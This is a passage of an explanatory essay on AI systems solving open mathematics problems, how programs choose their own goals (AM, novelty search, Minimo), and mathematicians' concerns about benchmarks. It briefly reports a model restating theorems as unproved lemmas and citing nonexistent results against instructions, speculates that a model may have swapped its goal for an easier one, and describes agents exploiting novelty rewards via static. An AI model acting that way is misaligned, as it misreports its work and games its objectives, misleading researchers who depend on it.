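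Independent checking has been slow and covered only a small part of the release. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts related to his field. According to Infobae, he thought only seven were relevant and found just one with a formal proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. The manuscripts can also be hard to read. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI garbage, although Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found the ones he looked at cited other people's work better.

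When the mathematician Melissa Lee asked another AI system, GPT-5.6 Sol, about one of the prominent results, it dismissed the result as a serious hallucination. This is weak evidence against the result, since Sol had resolved none of Bloom's 68 conjectures and may not be able to judge work at this level.

Bloom's list provides a better check, because he had fixed it before OpenAI published anything. By 29 October, Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark page listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, many of them through the October release. Astra had already solved five in the earlier tests. Since the page aims to include every solution from any source, OpenAI's published results probably cover no more than a quarter of the list. They still cover far more than the two problems Astra solved within the budget two months earlier, but the comparison is unfair because OpenAI's model did not have to work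 within $300 per problem or finish every proof in Lean.

### Why the counts differ

Some of the disagreement between reports comes from counting different things. Fakti.bg says the release covers 372 problems, but 372 is the number of families, and a family can include several related results. In September, OpenAI had spoken of more than 100 long-standing problems, and the advisory group of mathematicians it consulted on the release put the number of open questions solved in the "hundreds". These figures need not conflict. An OpenAI representative also said that about half of the results were released without full verification, whereas the 42% figure implies that 58% of the main results had no formal proof. These two figures may refer to different sets of results or different dates.

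DeepMind's "9 of 353" figure has the same difficulty because it counts formal statements. Adamczewski and Bloom found that the nine statements belong to seven problems, of which the system unambiguously resolved four. It settled only some parts or a variant of two others, and whether it resolved the last depends on how "density" is interpreted. DeepMind also reported 44 OEIS proofs, but Adamczewski found only 38 in the files it released.

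It is not always clear that a problem was open. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Bloom replied that "open" on his website meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) raises a related objection to the count of 13 successes in another AI search of 700 Erdős problems. The count includes both new solutions and old ones found in the literature, and nobody had independently confirmed that all 700 problems were open.

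The largest gap in announcements of solved problems is usually the number of failures. Adamczewski and Bloom, drawing on a lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao, describe announced solutions as "a numerator without a denominator". Ten solutions would suggest that a system can solve about half the problems people give it if it tried twenty, but that it will fail almost every time if it tried five thousand.

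| Results | Who chose the problems? | Tried | Resolved | Typical cost of a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsoukalas and colleagues, Erdős | Contributors to a public repository | 353 statements | 9 | A few hundred dollars |
| Tsoukalas and colleagues, OEIS | Gemini, using the team's criteria | 492 | 44 | About $10 |
| OpenAI, August | OpenAI | Not published | 10, some partial | About $200, if $2,000 is the total |
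| Adamczewski and Bloom | Bloom | 68 | 2 | $218 and $247 |
| OpenAI, October | Not fully known | About 4,000 | 372 families | Three hours of ChatGPT Pro |

The last column leaves out money spent on failures, which can greatly raise the cost per solution. Astra's two successes cost under $250 each, but running it on the whole list at $300 per attempt costs about $20,000, or roughly $10,000 per solution. Tsoukalas and colleagues acknowledge that finding out which of the 353 statements were tractable was a significant expense.

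OpenAI's October release gives an approximate number of problems tried, which is an improvement on August. But the success rate can't be calculated from the 372 families and roughly 4,000 problems, because a family may answer several of the original problems, and the model may have solved others that OpenAI considered too minor to publish. The total time used is just as uncertain. At three hours per problem, it would be 12,000 hours, or about 32 per family, but unsuccessful attempts may well have run longer. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve, which by the company's account number in the thousands. Mathematicians could use that list to see whether the failures were mostly harder problems or mostly in particular fields.

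### Subgoals and goals

There is good evidence that these systems set their own subgoals. One problem AlphaProof Nexus solved concerns the set $A$ of numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, and the set $B$ of numbers whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. Mathematicians wanted to know whether the sums of a number from $A$ and a number from $B$ make up at least some fixed positive share of the whole numbers up to $N$, however large $N$ gets.

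The system guessed that they do not. It reduced the problem to a few lemmas and passed them to AlphaProof, which proved all but the main one. The language model called this lemma "too monolithic" and split it up. One part is that the ratio of some power of 3 to some power of 4 comes as close to 1 as one likes. Another is that the sums leave a gap near each such near-coincidence. If both powers are close to $N$, the members of $A$ below that point reach only about $N/2$ and those of $B$ only about $N/3$, so no sum can fall between roughly $5N/6$ and $N$. Nobody had told the system to look for these near-coincidences. AlphaProof then proved all the parts.

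The system also often chose lemmas badly. In a sample of failed attempts, Tsoukalas and colleagues found that it frequently put the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words. It did this even when told not to. It also relied on lemmas that it described as known results but that did not exist. A lemma helps only if it is true and easier to prove than the theorem, and finding such lemmas is a large part of mathematical skill. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that in his own work discovering the statements of crucial lemmas is often much harder than proving them.

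The evidence that AI systems choose their own final goals is much weaker. In DeepMind's Erdős run and in FrontierMath Erdős, people had written or approved every statement before the system began. Gemini did choose among the OEIS conjectures, but people had proposed those conjectures and told it what to look for. AlphaProof Nexus also proved a conjecture that another computer program, Graffiti, had posed in 1996, but it received that conjecture as a given goal.

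The October release might be an exception. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions, because they were so specific or so contrary to what experts believed. They suggested that the model had posed these questions itself. The zeta function result is also ambiguous. Someone may have asked for a strip of fixed width, or the model may have been trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis and stopped at 7/8 when it could get no further. In the second case, it would have replaced its given goal with an easier one. The prompts would help distinguish these possibilities, but OpenAI has not published them. Infobae reports that the company did not answer the magazine's question about who had posed the problems.

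## How can a program generate its own goals?

Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's model posed some of its October questions itself. Some older, simpler programs certainly chose what to work on, and their designers published the rules for choosing. One explored mathematics in the 1970s. Later researchers built robots that form a new goal when something goes wrong, agents that seek out whatever is new to them, and theorem provers that write their own exercises.

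A program can easily produce candidate goals, even in the parcel robot's small building. Designers put most of their work into the selection criterion that ranks those goals, which is usually the source of these programs' failures.

### An agenda ranked by interest

Douglas Lenat wrote the program AM for his doctorate at Stanford. In *AM* (1976), he explains that he chose mathematics partly because he was looking for a science whose activities have no specific goal. He gave AM 115 concepts from elementary set theory, such as equality and union, and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, but no concept of number and no means of proving anything. Each concept was a record with about 25 slots for such things as its definition, examples and worth, and most slots began empty. AM only filled in slots, but this sometimes created new concepts, which had empty slots of their own.

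A task consisted of an action, a slot and a concept, as in "fill in examples of list equality". AM kept its tasks on an agenda and ran this loop:

1. Take the task with the highest priority.
2. Find the heuristics that apply to it and run them until the task's allowance of time or memory runs out.
3. Let those heuristics fill in slots, create concepts or propose further tasks. Each proposal comes with at least one reason and a score for that reason.
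4. Add the proposals to the agenda and start again.

Lenat illustrates this with the task about list equality. AM compared 244 random pairs of lists to find examples, and only two pairs were equal. This triggered a heuristic for tests that almost nothing passes. The heuristic proposed generalising the test because a slightly looser one might be more interesting. It scored that reason at three times the ratio of failures to successes, which here is 3 × 242/2, or 363 on a scale that runs to 1,000. AM loosened equality in this way and arrived at the relation "has the same length as", its first step towards numbers.

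AM then calculated a priority for the whole task. If the reasons have scores $R_1, R_2, \ldots$ and $W$ stands for worth, the formula is

$$\text{priority}=\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{\sqrt{R_1^2+R_2^2+\cdots}}{1000}\right)\times\left(0.2\,W_{\text{action}}+0.3\,W_{\text{slot}}+0.5\,W_{\text{concept}}\right).$$

For example, the task "check examples of primes" has four reasons, which score 200, 300, 200 and 500. The square root of the sum of their squares is about 648, so the first factor is 0.648. If checking has a worth of 100, the examples slot 700 and the concept of primes 800, the second factor is 630. Multiplying the two factors gives a priority of about 408. The priority also determined how long AM would spend on the task, at roughly one second of computing for every ten points.

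This formula was AM's selection criterion. Lenat called it an ad hoc guess and found that the details hardly mattered. He could move the threshold for "rarely satisfied" from 5% to 1% or 25% with almost no effect on what AM did. But he thought it essential that new reasons raise a task's priority, that repeated ones not raise it, and that tasks about worthier concepts come first. He fixed the worth of each action and slot by hand and wrote every rule for scoring reasons, and AM could not write new rules.

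AM went on to define multiplication, divisors and prime numbers, and it conjectured that every number has a unique factorisation into primes. One of its heuristics was to look at the inputs that give a function's smallest or largest results, if those results can be ordered. This led AM to the primes, which are essentially the numbers with the fewest divisors. It also led AM to study numbers with more divisors than any smaller number, such as 12 and 24. These were new to Lenat, although he later learned that Ramanujan had defined them in 1915.

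In *Evaluating AM* (1978), Lenat counted about 200 concepts that AM had created. He thought a mathematician might reasonably have considered about 130 of them, and about two dozen were significant. The other sixty or seventy were "real losers", including an operation that tests whether two things are equal and then inserts the word "true" or "false" into an unrelated set. AM's ratings partly separated the good concepts from the bad. All but two of the losers ended up with much lower worths than the winners, and AM spent about half as many tasks on each. However, Lenat judged the concepts and had also written the heuristics, which he likened to "compiled hindsight" because they came from mathematicians.

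### Why AM worked and why it stopped

AM moved from sets to numbers to primes and divisibility, then ran out of worthwhile things to do. Lenat's first explanation was that AM's heuristics suited the concepts it had started with, and it had no way to create better ones for the fields it had discovered. The obvious remedy seemed to be to let the program explore heuristics as it explored other concepts, so Lenat built a successor, EURISKO, to do this.

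Lenat found that modifying heuristics to produce useful new ones was much harder than he expected, and the difficulty changed his view of AM. *EURISKO* (1983) describes AM as a program that made small changes to pieces of code in the programming language Lisp, each of which defined a mathematical concept. Lisp is so closely related to mathematics that a small change often produced another sensible concept. For example, if the code for multiplication takes the same number as both inputs, the result is squaring. Heuristics have no such relationship with Lisp. When Lenat applied the same changes to useful heuristics, the results were almost always useless, and often worse than useless.

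In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and Brown asked where the meaning of AM's concepts resides. If the choice of Lisp had already filled the search space with good candidates, a crude interest score could look like mathematical taste. This would help explain why changing the numbers in the score made so little difference. It also suggests a reason for AM's decline, since a random change to a long definition is less likely to make sense than a change to a short one.

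*Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987), a preliminary paper about a partial rebuilding of AM, found a more specific fault. AM's step from sets to numbers relied on an operation called Canonize, which replaced every element of a collection with the same symbol, T, so three apples and three pears both became T, T, T. Lenat named these collections "Numbers", so part of the discovery was his. Canonize could recognise only a few simple ways of grouping collections, and its output had too little structure for it to use again, so it was no use after AM had applied it once.

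These explanations are compatible, but nobody has established how much each contributed. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a success for its novel behaviour but a methodological failure because no one had followed it up with studies of what caused its successes and failures.

### Goals that come from surprises

AM had no surroundings to deal with. A robot does, and what happens there can give it a reason to change its goal. Aha, Cox and Muñoz-Avila (2013), in *Goal Reasoning*, a collection of workshop papers, use that name for an agent's ability to formulate, select and manage its own goals. They argue that robots need it because designers can't specify the right goal for every situation a robot might meet. The best-known method is goal-driven autonomy, which works as follows:

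1. Predict the state that should follow from each action.
2. Compare the prediction with what the sensors report.
3. If they differ, look for an explanation.
4. Form a goal that would remove the cause or limit the damage.
5. Rank this goal against the existing ones and plan for whichever comes first.

Suppose the parcel robot enters room C expecting a dry floor and detects a puddle. If a pipe is leaking, its new goal might be to close the valve. If somebody has knocked over a bucket, it should fetch a mop instead. Either goal might take priority over delivering the parcel.

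Cox offers a theory of when an agent should form a new goal in response to a discrepancy. He says that a classical planner solves puzzles rather than problems because it has no access to the reasons for its goal. If someone scatters the blocks halfway through a plan, the planner works out how to stack them again, whether or not there is still any reason to. For Cox, a real problem is a situation that threatens to limit the agent's choices, either by putting its present or future goals at risk or by removing actions it could have used. By this standard, the missing roof in his example becomes a problem only once the owner's belongings are in the house.

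He therefore replaces the classical definition with one that doesn't supply a goal. The program receives the state it observes, the state it expected, its background knowledge and a history of its goals and plans. It must return an explanation of the problem, a new goal and a plan to achieve it. If someone asks why the program is putting a roof on the house, it can answer with the explanation.

Cox is right that such a program would know more about its goals than a classical planner does. But his definition of a problem depends on goals that the agent already has or might come to have, so it can't explain where all of the agent's goals come from. The definition also covers only threats. The unit-distance conjecture didn't threaten anyone's plans, so under this definition it would be a puzzle rather than a problem, as would most of pure mathematics.

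In Aha and colleagues' collection, Bobrow, Brinn and colleagues demonstrate the method with a simulated driver. They put a patch of ice at a junction where the car had to turn. Without goal reasoning, the program responded to the skid by turning the wheel further and hit a building. With goal reasoning, it detected that the car wasn't moving as predicted and suspended the goal of following its route. It pursued safety goals until the car had stopped beyond the ice. The program then planned a new route and added ice to its list of hazards, and the next time it steered around the patch. The simulation was simple, and this was a single demonstration in which the program had its safety goals from the start but determined when they should take priority.

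One weak point is explaining surprises. A car that fails to slow down may be on ice or may have broken brakes, and Bobrow and colleagues did not study how the quality of an explanation affects the choice of a safe response. Another is deciding which surprises matter. Cox tests his ideas on a simulated underwater vehicle that clears mines from a shipping lane, and he reports that in changing environments, true problems are difficult to separate from minor discrepancies. A program will keep abandoning its work if it reacts to every discrepancy, and will miss real problems if it ignores too many. The method also generates no goals when everything goes as predicted.

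### Rewards for novelty

Another approach is to reward the program for new experiences. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to take actions that earn a numerical reward. The reward is usually for success at a task, such as winning a game. An intrinsic reward depends instead on the program's history, such as whether it has done something similar before.

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley's novelty search, which they developed from 2008 onwards, is the simplest version. The program keeps an archive of past behaviours, each described by a few numbers. It scores a new behaviour $x$ by its mean distance from the $k$ most similar behaviours in the archive:

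$$\rho(x)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\text{dist}(x,\mu_i),$$

where $\mu_1,\ldots,\mu_k$ are those nearest neighbours. Suppose the behaviour is where a robot stops in a corridor, and on earlier runs it stopped 1, 2, 3 and 9 metres from the door. With $k=2$, three new runs would score as follows.

| Robot stops at | Two nearest past stops | Novelty score |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 m | 2 m and 3 m | (0.5 + 0.5)/2 = 0.5 |
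| 6 m | 3 m and 9 m | (3 + 3)/2 = 3 |
| 12 m | 9 m and 3 m | (3 + 9)/2 = 6 |

The program keeps the controllers that score highest, makes altered copies of them and runs those. Once it has recorded the stop at 12 metres, another run that ends there scores only (0 + 3)/2 = 1.5. The reward for any one place falls as the robot returns to it, so the search keeps moving to other places.

Lehman and Stanley tested this in a simulated maze where the direct route towards the exit led into dead ends. A robot solved the maze in only 3 of 40 runs when they selected controllers for getting close to the exit, but in 39 when they selected for novelty alone. But novelty search nearly always failed in a maze with an opening in its outer wall, because a robot could keep getting high scores by wandering into the empty space outside.

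The result also depends on what the designers count as a behaviour. Lehman and Stanley used the robot's final position, which has only two coordinates. Suppose they had used the picture from its camera, and the maze had contained a television showing random static. Even on a screen of 100 black or white pixels, two random frames differ in 50 pixels on average, and there are about $10^{30}$ possible frames, so nearly every new frame would be far from everything in the archive. A robot that sat in front of the television would keep scoring well without learning anything about the maze.

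A program rewarded for what it fails to predict is also drawn to television static, because static stays unpredictable however much the program practices. In 2018 Yuri Burda and colleagues put a television in a virtual maze and let a curiosity-driven agent change the channel. The agent then made much slower progress through the maze.

### Rewards for learning progress

One remedy is to reward improvement in the program's predictions. If $e(t)$ is its average prediction error on some activity at time $t$, its learning progress over a period of length $\tau$ is

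$$LP(t)=e(t-\tau)-e(t).$$

Suppose a robot can push a wall, roll a ball or watch static. Its prediction error has stayed at 0.02 for the wall and 0.9 for the static, but has fallen from 0.8 to 0.5 for the ball. If the robot were rewarded for prediction error, it would watch the static. Learning progress is the drop in that error, so a robot rewarded for it would roll the ball until it had little left to learn about it. In the 2000s, Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and Verena Hafner tested a similar criterion on a robot dog on a play mat. The robot moved from simpler activities to more complex ones without anyone setting the order.

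Learning progress also has drawbacks as a reward. The robot must try each activity several times before it can estimate its progress, which is impractical when there are thousands of activities. If it forgets something, it can earn the reward again by relearning it. The score also doesn't measure whether the knowledge is worth having, so a program could earn rewards for a long time by memorising a telephone directory.

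Open-ended learning applies similar ideas to whole series of tasks. POET, which Rui Wang and colleagues presented in 2019, generates obstacle courses for simulated two-legged walkers. It alters existing courses, discards those that are too easy or too hard for the current walkers, and gives priority to the most novel of the rest. Each walker trains on its own course, and the program regularly tests whether a walker from another course would do better there. Some of the courses POET reached were too hard for walkers that trained on them from the start, so training on easier courses first had helped. But the designers decided what a course could contain, such as gaps, stumps and rough ground. Once POET has tried the interesting combinations of these, it can only produce similar courses.

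### Conjectures that are hard but provable

The idea of a task just within reach applies well to mathematics, where a proof checker can verify whether the program has succeeded. *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) compares mathematics with board games such as Go, which programs have mastered by playing against themselves. The rules of Go specify the starting position and what counts as winning, whereas the axioms of arithmetic determine which proofs are valid but not which statement to try to prove.

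Their program, Minimo, must supply the statements as well as the proofs. It uses a small language model that starts with random settings and has never seen any human mathematics. A filter limits it at every point to symbols that could continue a well-formed statement, so even the untrained model produces meaningful conjectures, though most of them are false or trivial. Training repeats these steps:

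1. The model writes 200 conjectures, aiming for hard ones.
2. It tries to prove each of them with a search that may explore up to 1,000 steps. The same model judges which steps look promising.
3. For each proof it finds, the program calculates how likely the model was to choose those steps. It labels the least likely 10% of proofs "hard", the most likely 50% "trivial" and the rest "easy".
4. The model trains on the proofs and on the labelled conjectures, then starts again.

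If the model gives each step of a three-step proof a probability of 0.5, the whole proof has a probability of 0.125. At 0.1 per step, the probability is 0.001, and the conjecture counts as much harder. Difficulty therefore depends on the model's current ability, so as the model improves, old conjectures become easy and it has to find new ones. In Minimo, the model learns what hard conjectures look like from the labels, without a separate reward for choosing good conjectures, and the program then prompts it to generate more hard ones.

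At first, only 10–20% of Minimo's conjectures led to proofs, which gave it very little to learn from. Poesia and colleagues therefore had it learn from failed searches too. A search that fails to prove $2+1=0$ may prove $2+1=3$ along the way, so the program records the search as a successful proof of that statement. One search can yield hundreds of true statements. Without this step, Minimo's provable conjectures soon became easy for it and stayed easy.

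Poesia and colleagues trained Minimo for five rounds in each of three areas: propositional logic, arithmetic and group theory, which studies operations that can be undone. In group theory, the average proof of a conjecture grew from 2.67 steps in the first round to 5 by the later ones, and the longest from 4 to 9. The average grew less in arithmetic, from 2.36 to 3.35. A better test used theorems that people had chosen, 35 from a logic textbook and 10 from a game that teaches formal proof. Minimo had trained on none of these, but it solved more of them as it practiced on its own conjectures. Only the final version could prove that adding $m$ to the successor of $n$ gives the successor of $n+m$, which requires induction on the right variable. These theorems are elementary, but the training had used only the axioms.

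The conjectures themselves were less impressive. The one with the longest proof in group theory says that, for every element $g$ of a group,

$$\text{if } e=(g^{-1})^2,\ \text{ then }\ e^2=e\bigl(e\bigl(e\bigl((g^{-1})^2\bigr)\bigr)\bigr).$$

Here $e$ is the identity, which leaves anything it multiplies unchanged. Under the condition, $(g^{-1})^2$ is also $e$, so the conclusion reduces to $e=e$. Minimo had learned to make conjectures harder mainly by making them longer. Poesia and colleagues attribute this to the lack of lemmas. The program never adds a theorem to its library, so it must prove everything from the axioms, and proofs without lemmas can be exponentially longer than proofs with them. A growing library would let Minimo prove deeper theorems, but I doubt that it would be enough, because padded statements would still satisfy the criterion. AM, by contrast, had rules for judging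 whether a concept was interesting but could not prove anything.

Later work has applied similar criteria to much larger language models. In *STP* (2025), Kefan Dong and Tengyu Ma start with a model already trained on some mathematics and have it write variations on existing theorems. They train it to favour conjectures that it can prove in only a small share of its attempts. The system proved over a quarter of the statements in a large public collection, about twice as many as an earlier training method. Starting from human theorems makes the conjectures less likely to drift into padding, but it also means that people's choices shape them.

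Andrew Zhao and colleagues, in *Absolute Zero* (2025), had a model set itself short programming tasks. The reward for each task is 1 minus the model's success rate, or zero if the model always or never solves it. A task solved once in eight attempts therefore earns 0.875, while one solved seven times earns 0.125. Under this rule, a task that asked for the result of a random draw could earn a high reward through occasional lucky guesses. Zhao and colleagues rule out such tasks by allowing only programs that give the same output every time.

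Google DeepMind's AlphaProof can also generate its own problems, as subgoals toward a goal it was given. When a problem is especially hard, it can generate many variants and train on them before returning to the original.

### Who supplies the criterion?

AM generated its own goal of studying numbers with many divisors, and Minimo generated its odd theorem about groups, but people had written the rules that ranked these goals above the alternatives. The rankings can change a great deal during a run, as concepts gain worth or hard conjectures become easy, while the rule for calculating them stays the same. Designers also decide what counts as a threat in goal-driven autonomy and which behaviours count as far apart in novelty search.

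Changing the criterion changes what the program pursues. AM's users could interrupt it and raise or lower the interest of a concept. According to *Evaluating AM*, when a user made sets more interesting than numbers, AM stayed within the elementary theory of finite sets and never reached infinite ones.

A program might also revise its own criterion. Lenat stored EURISKO's control rules where the program could edit them, hoping it would improve them, but he reports that its edits always led to bugs. Better programming might fix the bugs, but the program would still need a test for whether an edit was an improvement, and that test would also be a selection criterion. Philosophers disagree about whether a criterion that comes from outside prevents a system from choosing its own ends. The criterion is harder even to state for a language-model agent with no task, because its preferences among goals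 come from training and nobody has written them down as a formula.

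## Can AI systems tell which mathematical problems are worth solving?

Minimo could grade its conjectures by difficulty, but its hardest theorem about groups was a padded version of $e=e$. One way to avoid worthless problems is to let a program choose among questions that mathematicians have already published. There are far more of these than anyone has time to read, so a program that could pick out the good ones would be useful even if it never posed its own.

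### Searching the literature

FAR, a 2026 system, is given a field of study instead of a problem. Techno-Science describes a trial of it in combinatorics, the study of arrangements and other discrete structures.

| Stage | Number | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the collection | 51,110 | |
| Papers relevant to the field | 5,245 | 10% |
| Conjectures or possible open problems in those papers | 6,453 | |
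| Problems left after a check on whether they were still open | 4,717 | 73% |
| Answers that FAR presented as new | 1,050 | 22% |
| Answers that other AI agents accepted | 598 | 57% |
| Results that passed a final filter for interest | 77 | 13% |
| Results that FAR's developers examined | 15 | 19% |

All 15 were correct, but somebody had obtained one of them a few months earlier, and FAR's literature searches had missed it. The developers examined results they found particularly interesting rather than a random sample, so it is hard to say how many of the other 62 are correct. Even in a random sample, 15 correct results out of 15 would be consistent with an error rate as high as 18%, since $0.82^{15}$ is about 0.05.

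FAR attempted all 4,717 problems and filtered only the answers for interest. This helped mathematicians decide which results to read, but FAR didn't choose problems by how interesting they were. The filter never assessed the problems FAR couldn't answer, which may have included some of the most important ones.

Techno-Science does not say what criterion the filter used or whether mathematicians would have chosen the same 77 results. The developers could test whether mathematicians agree by mixing the 77 with some of the 521 results the filter rejected and asking specialists to rank them without knowing which were which. Until someone does this, the filter may be selecting worthwhile problems, or it may just be selecting problems with well-known names attached.

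Other systems search the literature in similar ways. In *Bolzano* (2026), AI agents look for explicitly stated problems in papers on combinatorics and theoretical computer science. They check whether the paper or later work answers each problem, then write a self-contained version of it. For the papers from one conference, the developers report only four answers, all of which the original papers' authors had verified. Those authors posed the problems, so they are good judges of whether an answer matters as well as whether it is right.

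*Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026) applies a similar method to Banach spaces, which are often infinite-dimensional spaces with a notion of length. It records several ways an apparent solution can fall short. An agent sometimes finds a theorem in the literature and at first writes as if it had proved something new. It may also solve only a special case of the question, or find a real obstacle that arises only under an extra assumption.

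A program called AutoMath comes closer to choosing its own work. It builds a queue of open problems and picks some to attempt. *An automated proof that R(B_8,B_10)=37* (2026) reports one of its results, which can be stated in terms of a group of people where every two are either friends or strangers. Any group of 37 must contain two friends with at least 8 friends in common, or two strangers who are both strangers to the same 10 or more people. A group of 36 can avoid both.

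People posed the problems in all these collections. Choosing among them is much easier than choosing among all possible statements, because mathematicians rarely publish a question they consider worthless.

### Rediscovering a concept

*Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that writes its own mathematical statements. The researchers tested whether it could rediscover homology, which uses algebra to count the holes in a shape.

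In 1758 Leonhard Euler conjectured that every polyhedron with $V$ vertices, $E$ edges and $F$ faces satisfies $V-E+F=2$. A cube does, since $8-12+6=2$, but a polyhedron shaped like a picture frame gives 0. Mathematicians eventually explained the difference with three numbers that describe a surface. For spheres and rings, $b_0$ counts the separate pieces, $b_1$ is twice the number of holes, and $b_2$ is 1 if the surface has a single piece. These satisfy

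$$V-E+F=b_0-b_1+b_2,$$

which is $1-0+1=2$ for a sphere and $1-2+1=0$ for a ring. The test was to find both sides of this equation and relate them.

The data consisted of surfaces made of triangles. Two matrices described each surface, one recording which vertices each edge joins and the other which edges surround each triangle. The program has two agents, which it trains together by reinforcement learning:

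1. The conjecturing agent steers a search for formulas that fit the data. The formulas can use arithmetic, logic and some standard quantities from linear algebra: the dimensions, ranks and nullities of the matrices.
2. The sceptical agent decides which surfaces the conjecturing agent sees. It could, for example, introduce rings after the conjecturing agent has found a pattern in spheres.
3. An automated prover tries to prove each statement. If it succeeds and the statement passes some checks for triviality, the round ends. The conjecturing agent then gets its largest reward and the sceptical agent an equal penalty.
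4. If no statement qualifies, the round ends after 50 attempts. The conjecturing agent also earns a small reward for longer statements.

The rewards contain no reference to holes or Euler's formula, but the full system still produced a statement relating the two sides of the equation, and did so again with a more varied collection of surfaces. Aggarwal and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see which mattered. None of the reduced versions completed the task on spheres and rings, though most found the ingredients.

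| Version | Statements containing $V-E+F$ | Statements containing $b_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 2.5% | 5.7% |
| No reward for provable statements | 2.4% | 3.2% |
| No sceptical agent | 2.4% | 4.6% |
| Formula search alone | 0% | 0% |

The reward for provable statements seems to have helped the system find $b_1$, but it barely changed how often $V-E+F$ appeared. Whether the sceptical agent helped is less certain, because the confidence intervals for $b_1$ with and without it overlap.

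The program also started close to the answer. To get $b_1$, it only had to subtract the rank of one matrix from the nullity of the other. For a tetrahedron this is $3-3=0$, and for a ring made of 14 triangles it is $15-13=2$. Historically, the harder step was seeing that such matrices reveal the shape of a surface. Aggarwal and colleagues acknowledge that this was a breakthrough and that their experiments may not fully control for it. Still, the subtraction wasn't obvious, since the formula search alone never found it in 750 statements.

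They chose a known concept because interesting new ones are very hard to recognise. This made the result easy to assess, but it also means that people, not the program, recognised the concept. About 6% of the full system's statements contained $b_1$, and the program had no label for them. In an unexplored field, someone would have to notice the valuable statements without knowing what to look for.

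Aggarwal and colleagues doubt that this judgement can be automated directly. Machine learning needs an objective to optimise, and it is unclear to them whether one can capture what people value in mathematics, except in restricted cases. They think good ideas emerge as questions, attempted proofs and counterexamples interact, and that what counts as interesting depends on what mathematicians have already explored. They therefore gave the agents simple objectives and hoped that valuable concepts would emerge. The experiment shows that this can happen, but it provides only one familiar example, which is too little to tell how often it would.

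### Five versions of one goal

Mathematicians have also found it hard to say what they want from solved problems. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Tao (2026) starts with the goal "solve as many unsolved problems as possible" and revises it four times, because each version leaves out something mathematicians care about.

| What the goal requires | What a system could still do |
|---|---|
| Solve as many problems as possible | Submit incorrect proofs |
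| Also verify the solutions | Give a correct proof that nobody understands |
| Also communicate them so that mathematicians can understand | Give a readable proof that nobody absorbs or uses |
| Also have mathematicians digest and accept them | Leave the result isolated from the rest of its field |
| Also incorporate them into the field's definitive theory | Solve problems that are a poor use of everyone's time |

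The last entry in the right-hand column is not Tao's. He presents the fifth version as possibly final.

The second version is an improvement, and formal proof makes it much easier to achieve. But Tao reports that websites such as the Erdős problems database already contain dozens of AI-generated proofs. In many cases, no expert has volunteered to vouch for the proof, and some submitters say they aren't qualified to.

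The third version requires more than clear writing. Tao says that AI-written proofs often dwell on trivial steps and rush through the new ones. When human authors find a step difficult, they tend to leave signs, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, that help the reader see where to slow down. If an AI system removes these signs, its proof may be hard to learn from even if it is easy to read.

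The last two versions depend on other people. An author can make a result easier to absorb, but the community decides whether to accept it. Later, mathematicians may restate the result at its natural level of generality, find a better proof and put it in textbooks. Tao considers this stage the slowest, the most valuable and the least suited to optimisation by AI.

Tao argues that these revisions are needed now because the different goals of mathematics used to be met together. A person who solved a hard problem usually had to develop a new technique that others then learned and applied elsewhere, so the number of solved problems was a reasonable proxy for progress on the other goals. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being reliable when people make it a target. Tao thinks AI is especially likely to cause this, since generative models optimise for answers that look good and companies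 gain from results they can advertise.

The score in FAR's trial depends on the choice of goal. Counting every answer gives 1,050, while counting only those that passed a check gives at most 598, since approval from other AI agents is weaker than a formal proof. Neither count measures whether the problems were worth solving.

Even the fifth version still begins with "solve unsolved problems" and doesn't say which ones. Its final stage provides a criterion of sorts, because textbooks leave out results that nobody needs. But that judgement may take decades, so a system choosing a problem today would have to predict it. (Tao considers only problem solving here and says that theory building needs its own analysis.)

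Tao also proposes that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. At one manuscript a week, a seminar would take almost 14 years to cover the 722 that OpenAI released in October. Under this rule, choosing what to explain would matter much more, however many problems AI could solve.

### The Fields medallists' letter

On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, Tao (2026) published an open letter by 25 Fields medallists, including himself, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Later reports of 28 medallists presumably count people who signed afterwards. The letter grants that language models can "solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics", but objects to companies using such problems as benchmarks. According to Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods*,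 the letter calls this "detrimental to the science of mathematics, and to the mathematical community".

The letter mainly argues that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" and that the real goal is conceptual understanding. According to the Romanian translation in Digi24's *Cei mai mari 25 de matematicieni ai lumii avertizează asupra amenințării AI*, famous problems served as landmarks because a solution was a clear sign of new methods, which mathematicians then studied at length in lectures and discussions. Training in a field also develops the ability to ask new questions. If AI companies take over the problems, they may produce solutions without the methods, and students may get less practice at asking questions.

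The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* quotes the letter's claim that such processes "invariably take time and are based on human interaction". Crónica's *Élite matemática mundial alerta choque entre la IA y los objetivos* (2026) reports that the medallists still accept that AI can improve and speed up research, and that they think its effect will depend on who develops and controls it.

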